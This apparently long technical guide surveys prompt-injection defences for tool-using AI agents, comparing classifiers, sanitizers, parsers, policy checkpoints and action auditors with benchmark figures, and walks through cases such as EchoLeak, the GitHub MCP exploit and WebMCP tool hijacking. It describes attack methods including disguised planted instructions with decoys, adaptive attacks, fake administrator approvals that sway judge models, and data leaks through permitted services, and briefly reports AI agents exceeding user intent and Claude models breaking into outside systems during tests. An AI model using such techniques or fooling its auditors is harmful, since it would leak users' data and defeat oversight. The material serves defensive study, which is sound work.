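The GPT-4o figures come from Bhagwatkar and colleagues, whose "PI Detector" appears to be the same classifier. The Qwen figures come from Yu and colleagues. The AgentDyn figures come from *ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), which tested existing defences for comparison with its own.

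AgentDojo simulates banking, travel, office and chat tasks and plants attacks in the data that the agent's tools return. The classifier stopped most of these attacks but roughly halved the ordinary work the agent completed. On AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini, the agent completed 28 of the 60 ordinary tasks without the classifier and one with it.

AgentDyn has longer tasks than AgentDojo, so the classifier has more tool results to block by mistake. Its tool results also include legitimate instructions from third parties, like those in support tickets. A classifier that has learned to treat instructions in data as attacks will block many of these results.

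The low attack success rates on AgentDyn are therefore weak evidence of how well the classifier recognises attacks. An agent that can barely finish any task will rarely finish the attacker's task either. PIGuard, another classifier in the same test, also cut attack success to 1.43%, and benign utility fell to 16.67%. Meta's PromptGuard 2 left benign utility almost unchanged at 45.00%, but attacks still succeeded 35.54% of the time.

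The DeepSeek row should be read with more caution. In that test, repeating the user's request after the tool result reduced benign utility from 70% to 15%, although the same technique slightly improved it with GPT-4o-mini. Something in the set-up may have made every added defence look worse with DeepSeek, so the classifier may not account for all of the fall to zero.

In Shi and colleagues' PromptArmor tests on AgentDojo, ProtectAI's classifier flagged 28.41% of clean tool results and missed 22.03% of contaminated ones. If false blocks were independent, a job with three tool results, like the support assistant's, would have at least one false block about 63% of the time.

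PromptArmor did much better on the same benchmark. With GPT-4.1 as the editing model, it flagged 0.56% of clean results and missed 0.13% of contaminated ones, and no attack succeeded. The agent also ran on GPT-4.1, and without a defence, 54.53% of attacks against it succeeded. The same model can apparently recognise planted instructions when that is its only task, even though it often follows them while doing something else. GPT-3.5, an older model, was much worse at editing, flagging 11.24% of clean results and missing 15.74% of contaminated ones.

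### The Minimizer and the Sanitizer

Bhagwatkar and colleagues put one language-model filter on each side of the tool. For a single call, the process is:

1. The agent proposes a call with its arguments.
2. The Minimizer reads the user's request, the tool description and the arguments, and removes any information the task doesn't need.
3. The tool runs with the reduced arguments.
4. The Sanitizer reads the user's request and the tool result, and rewrites the result without anything that looks like a planted instruction.
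5. The agent receives only the rewritten result.

In failure (c), the Sanitizer might remove the planted text from the ticket. If it didn't, the Minimizer could still remove the other customer's order history from the assistant's `send_email` call, because the reply doesn't require it.

The researchers tested both filters with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, using one of the benchmark's standard attacks. Utility under attack is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes while an attack is present.

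| Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.02% | 50.01% | 57.69% |
| Classifier | 41.49% | 21.14% | 7.95% |
| Minimizer | 70.01% | 50.03% | 18.15% |
| Sanitizer | 74.09% | 69.15% | 0% |
| Minimizer and Sanitizer | 58.41% | 58.59% | 0% |

The Sanitizer stopped every attack. It also raised utility under attack by 19 points, because removing the planted text let the agent continue with the user's task. A filter that withholds the whole result can't raise utility this way.

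The Minimizer was less useful. It mainly stopped attacks that tried to send out personal data, and it sometimes removed details that the task needed. Adding it to the Sanitizer lowered benign utility by another 16 points and stopped no further attacks, since none had succeeded against the Sanitizer alone. It might still help against attacks that get past the Sanitizer, but the main test of such attacks, described below, used the Sanitizer alone.

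It is less certain that the Sanitizer itself reduces benign utility, because the measured drop was about nine points and the published margins of error overlap. The researchers examined nine tasks that failed more often with the Sanitizer in at least two of three runs. They attributed seven of the failures to mistakes by the agent and two to the Sanitizer removing something necessary. They also report no false positives, which is hard to reconcile with those two removals unless they counted false positives differently.

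Rewriting also takes more computation than deleting a passage, because the model has to write out everything it keeps. The system produced 2.67 times as many output tokens with the Sanitizer as without it. A builder should also check that rewriting leaves order numbers, dates and amounts unchanged. Ordinary code can do this by comparing the numbers in the original and rewritten results.

The Sanitizer also reduced attack success on three other benchmarks. On τ-bench, a set of conversational tasks to which the researchers added data-stealing attacks, attack success fell from 56.09% to zero and benign utility rose slightly. Attack success fell from 8.30% to 0.30% for the basic attacks on InjecAgent, and from 68.75% to 16.33% on Agent Security Bench. The paper's abstract nevertheless claims "perfect security" on all four benchmarks. The researchers attribute the remaining 16.33% to Agent Security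 Bench's scoring, which counts some harmless tool calls as successful attacks.

### How the same defence scores both 0% and 30%

Bhagwatkar and colleagues suspected that the standard attacks were too easy to spot. Many use a fixed format, such as a special tag or heading. The Sanitizer's model was about equally confident in its output whether or not a result contained an attack, which suggests that the decision was rarely difficult.

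They therefore built a harder test with three stages, each used only when the previous one failed. The first stage used an existing AgentDojo attack. The second used seven templates that disguised the instruction as harmless, trustworthy-looking information about the data, sometimes with an obvious fake attack beside it as a decoy. In the third, a language model with information about how the defence worked revised the attack over ten rounds, using feedback from the defence.

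They ran this test on AgentDojo's Slack suite, which simulates a workplace chat service. The figures for each stage are additional successes:

| Defence | Existing attack | Disguised templates | Adaptive attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 8.0% | 64.0% | 3.5% | 75.5% |
| Sanitizer | 0% | 12.5% | 17.5% | 30.0% |

The Sanitizer's attack success figures of 0% and 30% are both correct. The Sanitizer was the same throughout, but the figures measure different things. The 0% is the success rate of a familiar attack, and the first stage here reproduced it. The 30% is the share of cases in which at least one attempt succeeded after the attacker had tried several disguises and then revised the attack with knowledge of the defence.

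The same gap is larger for PromptArmor. Most of its failures came in the second stage, before the attack had adapted. The researchers think the two defences differ because of how they remove text. PromptArmor deletes only what its model identifies as an attack, so everything else reaches the agent unchanged. The Sanitizer writes a new result, so it depends less on recognising particular phrases. A decoy may also work better against deletion, since the model could remove the decoy and leave the real instruction.

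The people who designed the test also built the Sanitizer, so the comparison isn't neutral. They also write that the Sanitizer had a notable failure rate only in the third stage, although their table shows 12.5% in the second. But they had no reason to exaggerate their own defence's failures, so the 30% is probably not too high for an attacker with this much knowledge and feedback.

A real attacker may have less feedback. Somebody attacking the support assistant can file another ticket and see whether an email arrives, but doesn't normally learn what the filter removed. The shop should not reveal this, because an automatic reply such as "we removed a suspicious instruction from your message" would give the attacker much of the information that the third stage relied on.

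Other published filters have fared no better. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that adaptive attacks succeeded in most attempts against each of the four filters it tested.

### Passing on only the fields a task needs

Yu and colleagues base their parsing method on the observation that tools often return far more than the agent needs. An agent looking up an email address may receive a whole contact record, including a free-text comment where an attacker can plant instructions.

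Before each call, one system uses a language model to specify the expected data, its format, and the limits on its values. An age, for example, should be a number between 0 and 120. After the call, a model extracts the data that meets this specification, and the agent receives only that data.

If a tool always returns the same fields, ordinary code can do the extraction. For the order lookup, a builder could write:

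```python
import re

ORDER = re.compile(
    r"Order (\d{4}): ([a-z ]{1,30}), "
    r"(sent|delivered) (\d{1,2} [A-Z][a-z]{2})")

def parse_order(text):
    match = ORDER.fullmatch(text)
    if match is None:
        raise ValueError("unexpected order format")
    number, item, status, date = match.groups()
    return {"order": number, "item": item,
            "status": status, "date": date}
```

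This code can't follow planted instructions because it doesn't use a model to read the text. The item name is the weakest field, since thirty letters can hold a short instruction. The builder could close that gap by accepting only names from the shop's catalogue.

This doesn't work for a ticket, where the customer's own words are the data. For long texts of this kind, Yu and colleagues use a second check, CheckTool, which gives the text to a model and detects whether the model tries to call a tool. If it does, the system either rejects the text or asks the model to remove whatever triggered the call.

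They tested the two checks together with three open-weight models on AgentDojo. These are the results for the most successful of three fixed attacks:

| Agent model | Attack success, no defence | With both checks | Benign utility, no defence | With both checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 26.45% | 0.53% | 61.86% | 48.45% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.23% | 0% | 49.48% | 28.87% |
| Qwen3-32B | 29.82% | 0.11% | 83.51% | 45.36% |

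Almost no attacks succeeded, but the agents lost between a fifth and nearly half of their ordinary work. With Qwen3-32B, CheckTool caused much of the loss. Parsing alone kept benign utility at 63.92%, while CheckTool alone reduced it to 42.27%. Yu and colleagues found that the model often mistook normal data for a trigger and removed something essential. The support assistant would probably have the same trouble, because "please check my order" would reasonably lead a model to call `query_orders`.

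With Qwen3-32B, parsing alone let through about 1% of attacks on average across the three kinds. The paper gives 0.77% because its averages include runs without an attack, where the success rate is zero by definition. With gpt-oss-120b, the strongest attack still succeeded 4.53% of the time against parsing alone.

Giving the parsing model the full conversation as well as the tool result raised benign utility from 63.92% to 72.16% with Qwen3-32B but lowered it from 38.14% to 25.77% with Llama 3.1 70B. Builders therefore have to test this choice on the model they plan to use.

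The most serious limit of parsing is that a false value can have the right format. Yu and colleagues give the example of an agent that looks up a doctor's email address to send a payment and finds the attacker's address instead. The attacker's address is in the expected format, so the parser passes it on. AgentDojo mostly tests whether an attack can trigger an unauthorised tool call, so the low rates in the table don't cover this kind of attack.

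The shop can reduce this risk by deciding which source may supply each field. If the parser takes the customer's address only from the shop's account records, a false address in the ticket has no effect. This has the same drawback as the earlier rule that limits mail to the address on file.

### Calls made before the screen has finished

A screen can also fail because the agent acts before there is a result to examine. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) found this in *WebMCP-Phalanx*, a defence for agents that work inside a web browser. WebMCP is a draft web standard that lets a page offer tools to such an agent. Pages often include scripts from advertisers and other outside companies, any of which can also register tools.

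The defence uses two agents. A quarantine agent without tools reads tool descriptions and results, and forwards what it judges safe to a privileged agent, which has tools and does the user's work.

In the tests on tool results, one malicious tool returned text that directed the agent to a second tool, which sent the user's data to the attacker. Without a defence, 42 of 80 attacks succeeded, compared with 2 under the full defence.

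In those two cases, the privileged agent called the second tool on its own initiative because the tool's name suited the user's task. It made the call either before the first tool had run or in the same turn, so the quarantine agent had nothing to read yet and did not misjudge the planted text.

Lee and colleagues propose holding back every call until the system has checked all the tool names and descriptions the agent can read. This may not be enough, because the second tool had a harmless description and returned a harmless status message. The check would have to notice that the name was the lure, or that an outside script had registered the tool. The same weakness appeared in a separate test on tool descriptions. An attacker who knew the quarantine agent's instructions got 15 of 16 planted instructions past the agent by moving them into the tool's name, typically after one rewrite.

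A much simpler defence, which replaced everything the tools returned with a placeholder without reading it, also gave 2 in 80. If the agent needs to know only that a tool has finished, a builder can do the same and save the cost of a model. This can't work for `read_ticket`, because the agent needs the text that the tool returns.

Lee and colleagues also tested removing the source of planted text after the text had entered the agent's context. A tool on one page returned instructions for a bank transfer, and the agent then moved to a second page. Removing the tool at that point reduced attack success only from 80% to 70%, because the text was still in the conversation history. When the system also stopped the agent from relying on the tool's old results, attack success fell to zero. A gateway that discovers a bad result late therefore needs a way to remove it from the agent's context as well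 as cut off the tool server.

### EchoLeak

One well-documented attack got past a classifier in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can read an employee's email and files to answer questions. In January 2025 the security company Aim Security found that an outsider could make Copilot leak internal data by sending the employee a single email. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack, known as EchoLeak, in *EchoLeak*.

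Microsoft already had a classifier that looked for planted instructions, but the email got past it because the text was worded as an ordinary business request to the human recipient. When the employee later asked Copilot a relevant question, Copilot retrieved the email along with the internal documents and followed the email's instructions. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything.

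A single case doesn't give a miss rate, but it shows why wording is weak evidence that an instruction was planted. Colleagues often ask each other to collect files, so a classifier strict enough to block that request would probably also block a good deal of normal office email.

A checkpoint that handled only tool calls wouldn't have detected the data leaving, because no tool call carried it out. Copilot couldn't send email by itself. It put the data into a web address in its answer, and the employee's own software contacted that address automatically when it displayed the answer. Two further safeguards, one on links and one on which sites the software could contact, failed to prevent this.

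Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim Security published the details in June, and reported no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft's changes reportedly included an option to stop Copilot from reading external messages in some situations. The option makes Copilot less useful for questions about those messages, but it protects against instructions planted in them without having to detect the instructions.

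### How often newer models are misled without a filter

Most of these tests used models from 2024 and 2025, and a filter has less to do if the model itself resists planted instructions. The best comparison of an old and a newer model comes from the undefended agents in the ActGuard paper by Wang and colleagues. All three models faced the same 560 attacks on AgentDyn:

| Agent model | Attack success rate | Benign utility |
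|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 51.07% | 46.67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 14.11% | 5.00% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 5.36% | 70.00% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed the attacker's instructions in about 30 cases, compared with 286 for GPT-4o-mini. It also completed the most ordinary tasks, so its low attack success rate isn't due to a lack of ability. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed only 3 of the 60 ordinary tasks, so a lack of ability may well explain its low rate.

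The rate for DeepSeek-V4-Flash also depended on the kind of task. It was 8.00% on everyday tasks such as handling messages and files, 6.67% on shopping and 1.11% on GitHub tasks.

This resistance weakens the case for a filter. A perfect filter would have prevented 286 successful attacks against GPT-4o-mini, and a builder might accept losing some work to false blocks for that protection. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it would have prevented only 30, but each false block would still disrupt as much work. A filter that was worth having in 2024 may therefore do more harm than good with a newer model, unless its false-block rate has also fallen.

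However, these attacks were fixed, and the Sanitizer's results show how much fixed attacks can understate the risk. A persistent attacker might succeed considerably more than 5.36% of the time against the same model. The rate for DeepSeek-V4-Flash also can't be assumed to hold for the current Claude, GPT and Gemini models. To find out what a filter would add, a builder first needs to measure how often the chosen model is misled without it.

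A model may also resist planted instructions but still accept false data, as the TrustShiftProbe tests showed. Most of the altered results in those tests contained no instruction for a filter to find.

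## Judging whether a permitted call serves the user's request

Failure (c) can get past every check described so far. In its hardest version, a ticket opened in a customer's name leads the support assistant to email that customer's order history to a new address, and the access rules allow it. The arguments match no attack pattern, the tool descriptions are accurate, and a filter on tool results may miss planted text that reads like an ordinary request. The remaining check is whether the employee's request called for the email, which can't be determined from the email alone.

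### The same call from two sources

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, isolated this problem with 123 pairs of cases built from AgentDojo calls. Each call was the decisive one in an ordinary task (97 pairs) or an attack (26 pairs). Both cases in a pair contain the same call, the same instruction asking for it, and the same control text. In the first case, the instruction came from the user and the control text from a tool result. In the second, Ray swapped the sources. If only the user can authorise a call, the call is authorised in the first case but not the second.

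Three small open-weight models then rated the risk of each version. A model's score is the share of pairs in which it rated the unauthorised version riskier, with ties counting as half.

| Judge | Unauthorised version rated riskier | Tie | Authorised version rated riskier | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B model | 0 | 123 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 3B model | 15 | 108 | 0 | 0.561 |
| 7B model | 116 | 6 | 1 | 0.967 |

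A filter that reads only the call must score 0.5, because it receives the same input for the authorised and unauthorised versions. Changing its threshold doesn't help. If it blocks 30% of these calls, it blocks 30% of the authorised ones and misses 70% of the unauthorised ones. The two error rates always add up to 100%, however capable the filter's model is.

Access to the context isn't enough either. The 3B model had the same information as the 7B model but gave both versions the same rating in 108 of the 123 pairs.

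The 0.967 score is encouraging, but it comes from an easy test. The judge received each text with its source clearly marked, and the instruction was worded the same in both versions, so nobody had disguised it to fool the judge. The score also measures only which version in each pair the model rated higher, so a single threshold might not separate all the authorised calls from the unauthorised ones. Ray doesn't present the score as an estimate of accuracy on real agents.

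### What a checkpoint can enforce by rule

It would be much better if a fixed rule could decide whether a call serves the user's request, without a model. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which policies a mechanism can enforce if it only watches a program's steps and stops the program before a forbidden one. Firewalls, reference monitors and checkpoints that only allow or block calls all work this way.

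Such a mechanism knows what has happened so far. It doesn't know what will happen later, or what would have happened under other circumstances. Schneider proved that it can therefore enforce only safety properties, which are policies under which some identifiable bad thing must never happen. Three policies for the support assistant show where the line falls:

- "The assistant never calls `issue_refund`" is a safety property, and a checkpoint can enforce it by refusing the call.
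- "Every ticket eventually gets a reply" is not a safety property, because at any given moment the reply might still come. Adding a one-day deadline makes it one, but a checkpoint still can't enforce it, since blocking calls doesn't produce a reply. Schneider notes that some safety properties have no enforcement mechanism of this kind.
- "No email depends on private data" is not a safety property either. Whether an email depends on a private record is partly a matter of what the email would have contained if the record had been different.

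Failure (c) is most like the last of these. If the planted text caused the email, the assistant wouldn't have sent it without that text. A checkpoint can't observe whether that is true, because the run without the planted text never took place.

A checkpoint can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as Schneider's example of forbidding any message after any file read. The checkpoint then only has to remember whether a read has occurred. This rule stops the program from mailing out what it has read, but it would also make the support assistant useless, because the assistant has to read a ticket before replying to it.

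Ray's theorem adds a condition about the information available to a checkpoint that must decide before an irreversible action. Such a checkpoint can stop every violation without interfering with any compliant run if and only if the policy is a safety property and the available information is enough to identify the permitted histories.

The proof is simple in outline. A checkpoint that recognises permitted histories can track the current one and refuse any call that would take it outside the permitted set. Conversely, a checkpoint that meets both requirements leaves exactly the permitted histories unchanged, so it already recognises them.

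Ray illustrates the theorem with three policies for an assistant that sends emails and payments. The assistant must not pay any recipient more than a daily cap, must send nothing after the user revokes its access, and must not email personal data to a recipient who isn't on an approved list. A checkpoint could apply them like this:

```python
def permitted(call, state):
    if call["tool"] == "transfer":
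        key = (call["to"], state["date"])   # date from a trusted clock
        return state["spent"].get(key, 0) + call["amount"] <= DAILY_CAP
    if call["tool"] == "send_email":
        if state["access_revoked"]:
            return False
        return (call["to"] in APPROVED
                or not contains_personal_data(call["body"]))
    return False
```

After each permitted payment, the checkpoint adds the amount to that recipient's total for the day. The cap needs only this total, and revocation needs only a yes-or-no value, so ordinary code can enforce both exactly. Checking the approved list is also a simple lookup. But no field records whether an email contains personal data, so a person or a model has to read the email and decide the value of `contains_personal_data`. The theorem assumes the supplied facts are correct, so the checkpoint enforces the third policy only as well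 as that judgement.

A builder can sometimes replace a judgement with a check against stored data. If the shop allows email only to the address on file, the system can check the recipient with a lookup, though this has the drawback for customers described earlier. The system can't look up whether the employee wanted a particular email unless the employee approves each one.

Ray also shows that better judging can't make up for missing information. For a single decision, the available information sets the lowest false-block rate that any model or combination of models can achieve at each miss rate. More information can't make the best possible rule worse, but it can make a particular model less accurate. The trade-off is harder to work out in a live agent, because a blocked call can change what the agent tries next.

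### How far the comparison with SQL injection holds

David C, the National Cyber Security Centre's technical director for platforms research, considers it dangerous to compare prompt injection to SQL injection. Engineers with a background in web security may make that comparison and expect a similar cure.

Prompt injection and SQL injection have a lot in common. In David C's example, a recruiter's system uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides an instruction in their CV telling the model to approve it. As in SQL injection, text from an outsider ends up directing a program that has more authority than the outsider. Prompt injection could also follow a similar course. By David C's account, SQL injection peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. It became rare only after a decade of breaches had led to better defaults.

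As explained earlier, the comparison does not extend to the cure, because a language model has no built-in division between instructions and data. Failure (c) shows the same problem at the checkpoint. The call to `send_email` already puts the command (the tool's name) and the data (the recipient's address) in separate fields, so the mail server never treats the address as a command. But the attacker has influenced which address the model chose, and no separation inside the call can correct that choice.

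Ray's experiment partly answers David C. The 7B model nearly always responded to the label showing where an instruction came from, so models can evidently learn to treat the two sources differently. But it still failed in seven pairs, on text that nobody had written to deceive it. A correctly written parameterised query, by contrast, keeps data from becoming a command whatever the attacker types. The experiment therefore supports David C's view that methods like the one Ray tested reduce the risk without removing it.

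David C recommends putting more effort into fixed safeguards that limit what the system can do, and being wary of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. One suggestion, from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is to reduce a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. While reading a customer's ticket, the support assistant could then do only what that customer could do, such as look up their own orders. For order lookups, this has the same effect as the earlier Cedar rule, including its weakness against a ticket opened in the victim's name. Provenance tracking goes further and tries to build the missing boundary outside the model.

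A series of failed tool calls in the logs may also be an early warning, because an attacker will probably need several attempts to refine an attack. David C suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

### Auditing each call in context

Another response is to give the checkpoint the context that the call lacks. Before each call, an action auditor reads the user's request and the agent's history and checks whether the call fits. The auditor starts from a specific call and can look for what led to it, whereas a filter on tool results must classify text as suspicious or not before its effect is known.

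ActGuard, which Wang and colleagues published in September 2026, works like this:

1. When the agent proposes a call, it also predicts one to three tools that it will probably use next.
2. When the next call arrives, ActGuard compares its tool with the prediction. A mismatch doesn't block the call, because the agent may have a good reason to change course.
3. If the tool is unexpected, ActGuard retrieves the five most relevant passages from earlier tool results and estimates how strongly each one pushed the agent towards that tool.
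4. If the tool is expected, ActGuard searches the earlier results for passages that match the call's arguments, such as an email address.
5. A verifier model, normally GPT-5 mini, reads the request, the call, the earlier results and the retrieved passages. If it finds no planted instruction, the call goes ahead.
6. If it does find one, ActGuard masks only the malicious passages. The agent then proposes a new call, which goes through the same audit.

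The estimate in step 3 compares the probability of each tool with and without the passage. Leaving out an adjustment for the length of the tools' names, it is:

```text
score = log( P(proposed tool | full history) / P(proposed tool | passage removed) )
      - log( P(expected tool | full history) / P(expected tool | passage removed) )
```

Suppose a passage in the ticket raises the probability of `send_email` from 0.1 to 0.8 and lowers that of `query_orders`, the expected tool, from 0.8 to 0.1. The score is log 8 − log ⅛, or about 4.2. A passage that changes neither probability scores zero. Any passage that scores above zero goes to the verifier.

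This calculation gives ActGuard some information about the run that never took place, whereas Schneider's mechanisms have none. The calculation is only an estimate, partly because its probabilities come from a small stand-in model, Llama 3.1 8B, rather than the agent's own model.

In failure (c), both tools are expected, so detection depends on the search in step 4. If the assistant looks up another customer's orders, ActGuard traces the customer number back to the planted passage in the ticket. In tests, removing this step raised attack success on AgentDyn's everyday tasks from 3.0% to 24.5%.

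The results for all of AgentDyn depend heavily on the agent's model:

| Agent model | Attack success, no defence | With ActGuard | Utility under attack, no defence | With ActGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 51.07% | 2.14% | 35.36% | 47.50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 14.11% | 2.32% | 7.68% | 26.07% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 5.36% | 0% | 67.68% | 57.50% |

With GPT-4o-mini, ActGuard stopped nearly all attacks and helped the agent complete more user tasks. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, utility also rose when there was no attack, from 5.00% to 26.67%. ActGuard's prompt includes an instruction to keep using tools until the task is complete, which may explain some of the improvement.

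ActGuard did less well on the newest model. Across 560 attack runs, it prevented 30 successful attacks, but the agent completed 57 fewer user tasks. The set-up may partly explain this drop, as it may for the other defences tested on this model, but a builder with a resistant model should still measure the loss in completed tasks before adding an auditor.

ActGuard's performance also depends on which model it uses as the verifier. With GPT-5 mini, 87.5% of the passages the verifier flagged were real attacks, compared with 69.0% with GPT-4o-mini. Utility under attack also fell to 23.96% with GPT-4o-mini, lower than with no defence. ActGuard roughly doubled the average time per task, from 54 to 106 seconds.

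ActGuard has a more basic gap in how it handles false data. Its verifier is instructed to accept a passage that supplies a detail the task needs, such as the account number for a bill the user wants to pay. Without this rule, the agent could hardly pay a bill. But a false account number would also fit the rule, and a false email address in a customer's ticket might too.

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGuard*, trained a 4B-parameter model to do the whole audit. It takes the user's request, the tool descriptions, the history and the proposed call, then labels the call safe or unsafe. The training examples include safe and unsafe runs with the same history up to the risky step, so the model has to learn what makes that step wrong. Other examples show harmless uses of the same tools, so that the model doesn't learn to label calls unsafe just because they use particular tools.

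With an agent based on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, StepGuard limited attack success to 1.2% on AgentDojo and 9.3% on AgentDyn. Compared with no guard, average attack success fell by 77.3% and average utility by 2.8 percentage points. In a separate test of its labels on recorded examples, StepGuard wrongly flagged about 22% of the safe ones and missed about 14% of the unsafe ones. The loss of utility may therefore be larger in other kinds of work than on the two benchmarks.

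### When the attacker can influence the auditor

An auditor that reads the agent's history also reads any text an attacker has planted there. Ray added a short false claim of administrator approval to the text that 11 judge models were rating. The miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight models and did not clearly change for the other three. The spending cap and the revocation rule don't have this weakness because neither depends on the text.

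Wang and colleagues tried a similar attack on ActGuard by planting an instruction for the verifier to declare the passage harmless, but attack success didn't rise. They attribute this to the verifier receiving the passage as evidence to examine, separate from its own instructions. They also repeated the planted text many times to overwhelm the search for relevant passages. This didn't raise attack success either, but it stopped the agent from finishing some tasks. Both attacks used fixed wording, so they don't test ActGuard against an attacker who keeps revising the text. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't cover adaptive attackers.

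*How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes Anthropic's solution, an auditor that approves or blocks a coding agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to, without seeing the untrusted text. The auditor runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The system removes tool results, where planted text usually arrives, and the agent's own messages, which might persuade the auditor to approve a bad call.

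Anthropic also found that an auditor that read only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for, as Ray's experiment would suggest. Adding the tool results and the agent's messages made the auditor worse at catching an agent that went beyond its instructions.

| Test set | Result |
|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees' agents | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
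| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% missed |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% missed |

With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for excessive actions could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the auditor recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" doesn't clearly authorise overwriting the project's history. None of the three sets was designed to measure agents misled by planted text, so they are only indirect evidence about prompt injection.

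Without tool results, the auditor also can't check where a value came from. In failure (c), it would have the employee's request to reply to a ticket, but not the identity of the customer who wrote the ticket or the address on file. Lookups for the right and wrong customer would look much the same. The shop could solve this by giving the auditor the customer's number and address directly from its own records, as long as the attacker can't edit those records.

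An auditor also has to be compared with the person it replaces. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and that automatic review did at least as well as manual review on every measure the company tested. This approval rate suggests that manual approval is a weak last defence when a harmful call looks routine, though it doesn't prove that users are careless, since most prompts are probably for safe commands.

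### The GitHub case, call by call

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates this kind of failure with real tools. The researchers used GitHub's official tool server to connect Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to a GitHub account with one public code repository and several private ones. Anyone can file an issue (a bug report) on a public repository, and the researchers filed one containing planted instructions.

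The user then asked the agent to look at the public repository's open issues. It made three kinds of call:

1. It read the issues, as the user had asked.
2. It read information from the private repositories.
3. It opened a pull request (a proposed change to the code) in the public repository, where anyone could read it. The text included the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

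All of these calls went through the tool server, so a gateway in front of it would have received every one. The table shows what each check would probably have returned.

| Check | Read the public issues | Read the private repositories | Open the pull request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access rules, with a token for the whole account | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Access rules, with a token for the public repository only | Allow | Block | Allow |
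| Argument scan for attack patterns | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Tool description check | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Screening of the result | Might flag the planted issue | Nothing to find | Nothing to find |
| Auditor with the user's request | Allow | Probably block | Probably block |

The description check finds nothing because the tools were genuine and unaltered. Of these checks, only screening the issues could have caught the attack before it misled the agent. Invariant Labs says that many off-the-shelf detectors miss this attack, but it doesn't name them or give a miss rate, and it sells a competing product. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each call by default, though Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow".

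This case is easier for an auditor like Anthropic's than failure (c). The user named one public repository, so reading a private one falls outside the request, and the auditor can detect that without reading the planted issue.

Invariant Labs proposes a fixed rule that limits the agent to one repository per session. This is a safety property much like Schneider's rule about files and messages. The checkpoint records the first repository and refuses calls to any other, so it would have blocked the attack at the second step. The rule would also block a legitimate request to compare two repositories. Since MCP no longer has sessions, the builder also needs another way to tell when one task ends and the next begins.

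GitHub has since added two relevant protections. One, announced in August 2025, scans tool calls involving public repositories for passwords, access keys and similar secrets (GitHub, 2025). It probably would not have stopped this leak, because a salary and a project name don't look like credentials.

In December, GitHub (2025) introduced an optional lockdown mode for public repositories. According to GitHub's documentation, it hides issues, comments and other content unless the author has permission to change the repository's code. With this mode on, the planted issue shouldn't have reached the model, whatever its wording. But the agent also couldn't have read genuine bug reports from the public, which may be what a user asking about open issues wants.

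## Limiting the damage when the model has been misled

Since planted text will sometimes get past all of these checks, a builder should also limit what a misled model can do. These limits rely mostly on facts a program can look up, such as an email's recipient or the system that supplied a value.

### Where data may go

The simplest limit is a list of permitted destinations. For example, the earlier rule lets the support assistant send mail only to the address on file, even if a ticket has completely misled the model. Network rules can restrict web addresses in the same way.

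The limit has to be in the network, not just in the model's instructions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. A network that blocked outside connections would have protected those systems regardless of what the models had been told.

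Data can still leave through a permitted destination. Many allowlists name a whole service, which the attacker may also be able to use. In the GitHub case described earlier, the agent published private data in a public repository, so a list that permitted only GitHub would have allowed every call.

EchoLeak, the 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, also used a permitted service. Copilot's answer could load content only from listed sites, but one of them was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch pages from other addresses on request. Reddy and Gujral report that the data left through that service.

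A useful list therefore names particular repositories or mailboxes rather than whole domains, and leaves out any site that forwards requests elsewhere. It should also cover tools that appear only to read data, because a request for a web page can carry private data in its URL.

### Limiting what each tool receives

A builder can also restrict which data a permitted tool gets. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, tested this on WebMCP, the draft browser standard described earlier. They assumed that the attacker controlled an outside company's script on the page, and compared two ways to use it. In tool hijacking, the script replaces a legitimate tool with a malicious one of the same name. In tool framing, the script adds a new tool and describes it as a normal part of the job.

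The figures are averages for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. An attack counts as successful if the agent calls the malicious tool and task data reaches the attacker.

| Attack | Attack success, no defence | Tasks completed, no defence | Attack success with the matching defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacking: replace a tool during the session | 94% | 18% | 0% |
| Hijacking: register the tool's name first | 100% | 17% | 0% |
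| Framing: misleading description | 59% | 81% | 0% |
| Framing: instruction inside a very long description | 36% | 85% | 0% |
| Hijacking and framing combined | 61% | 85% | 0% |

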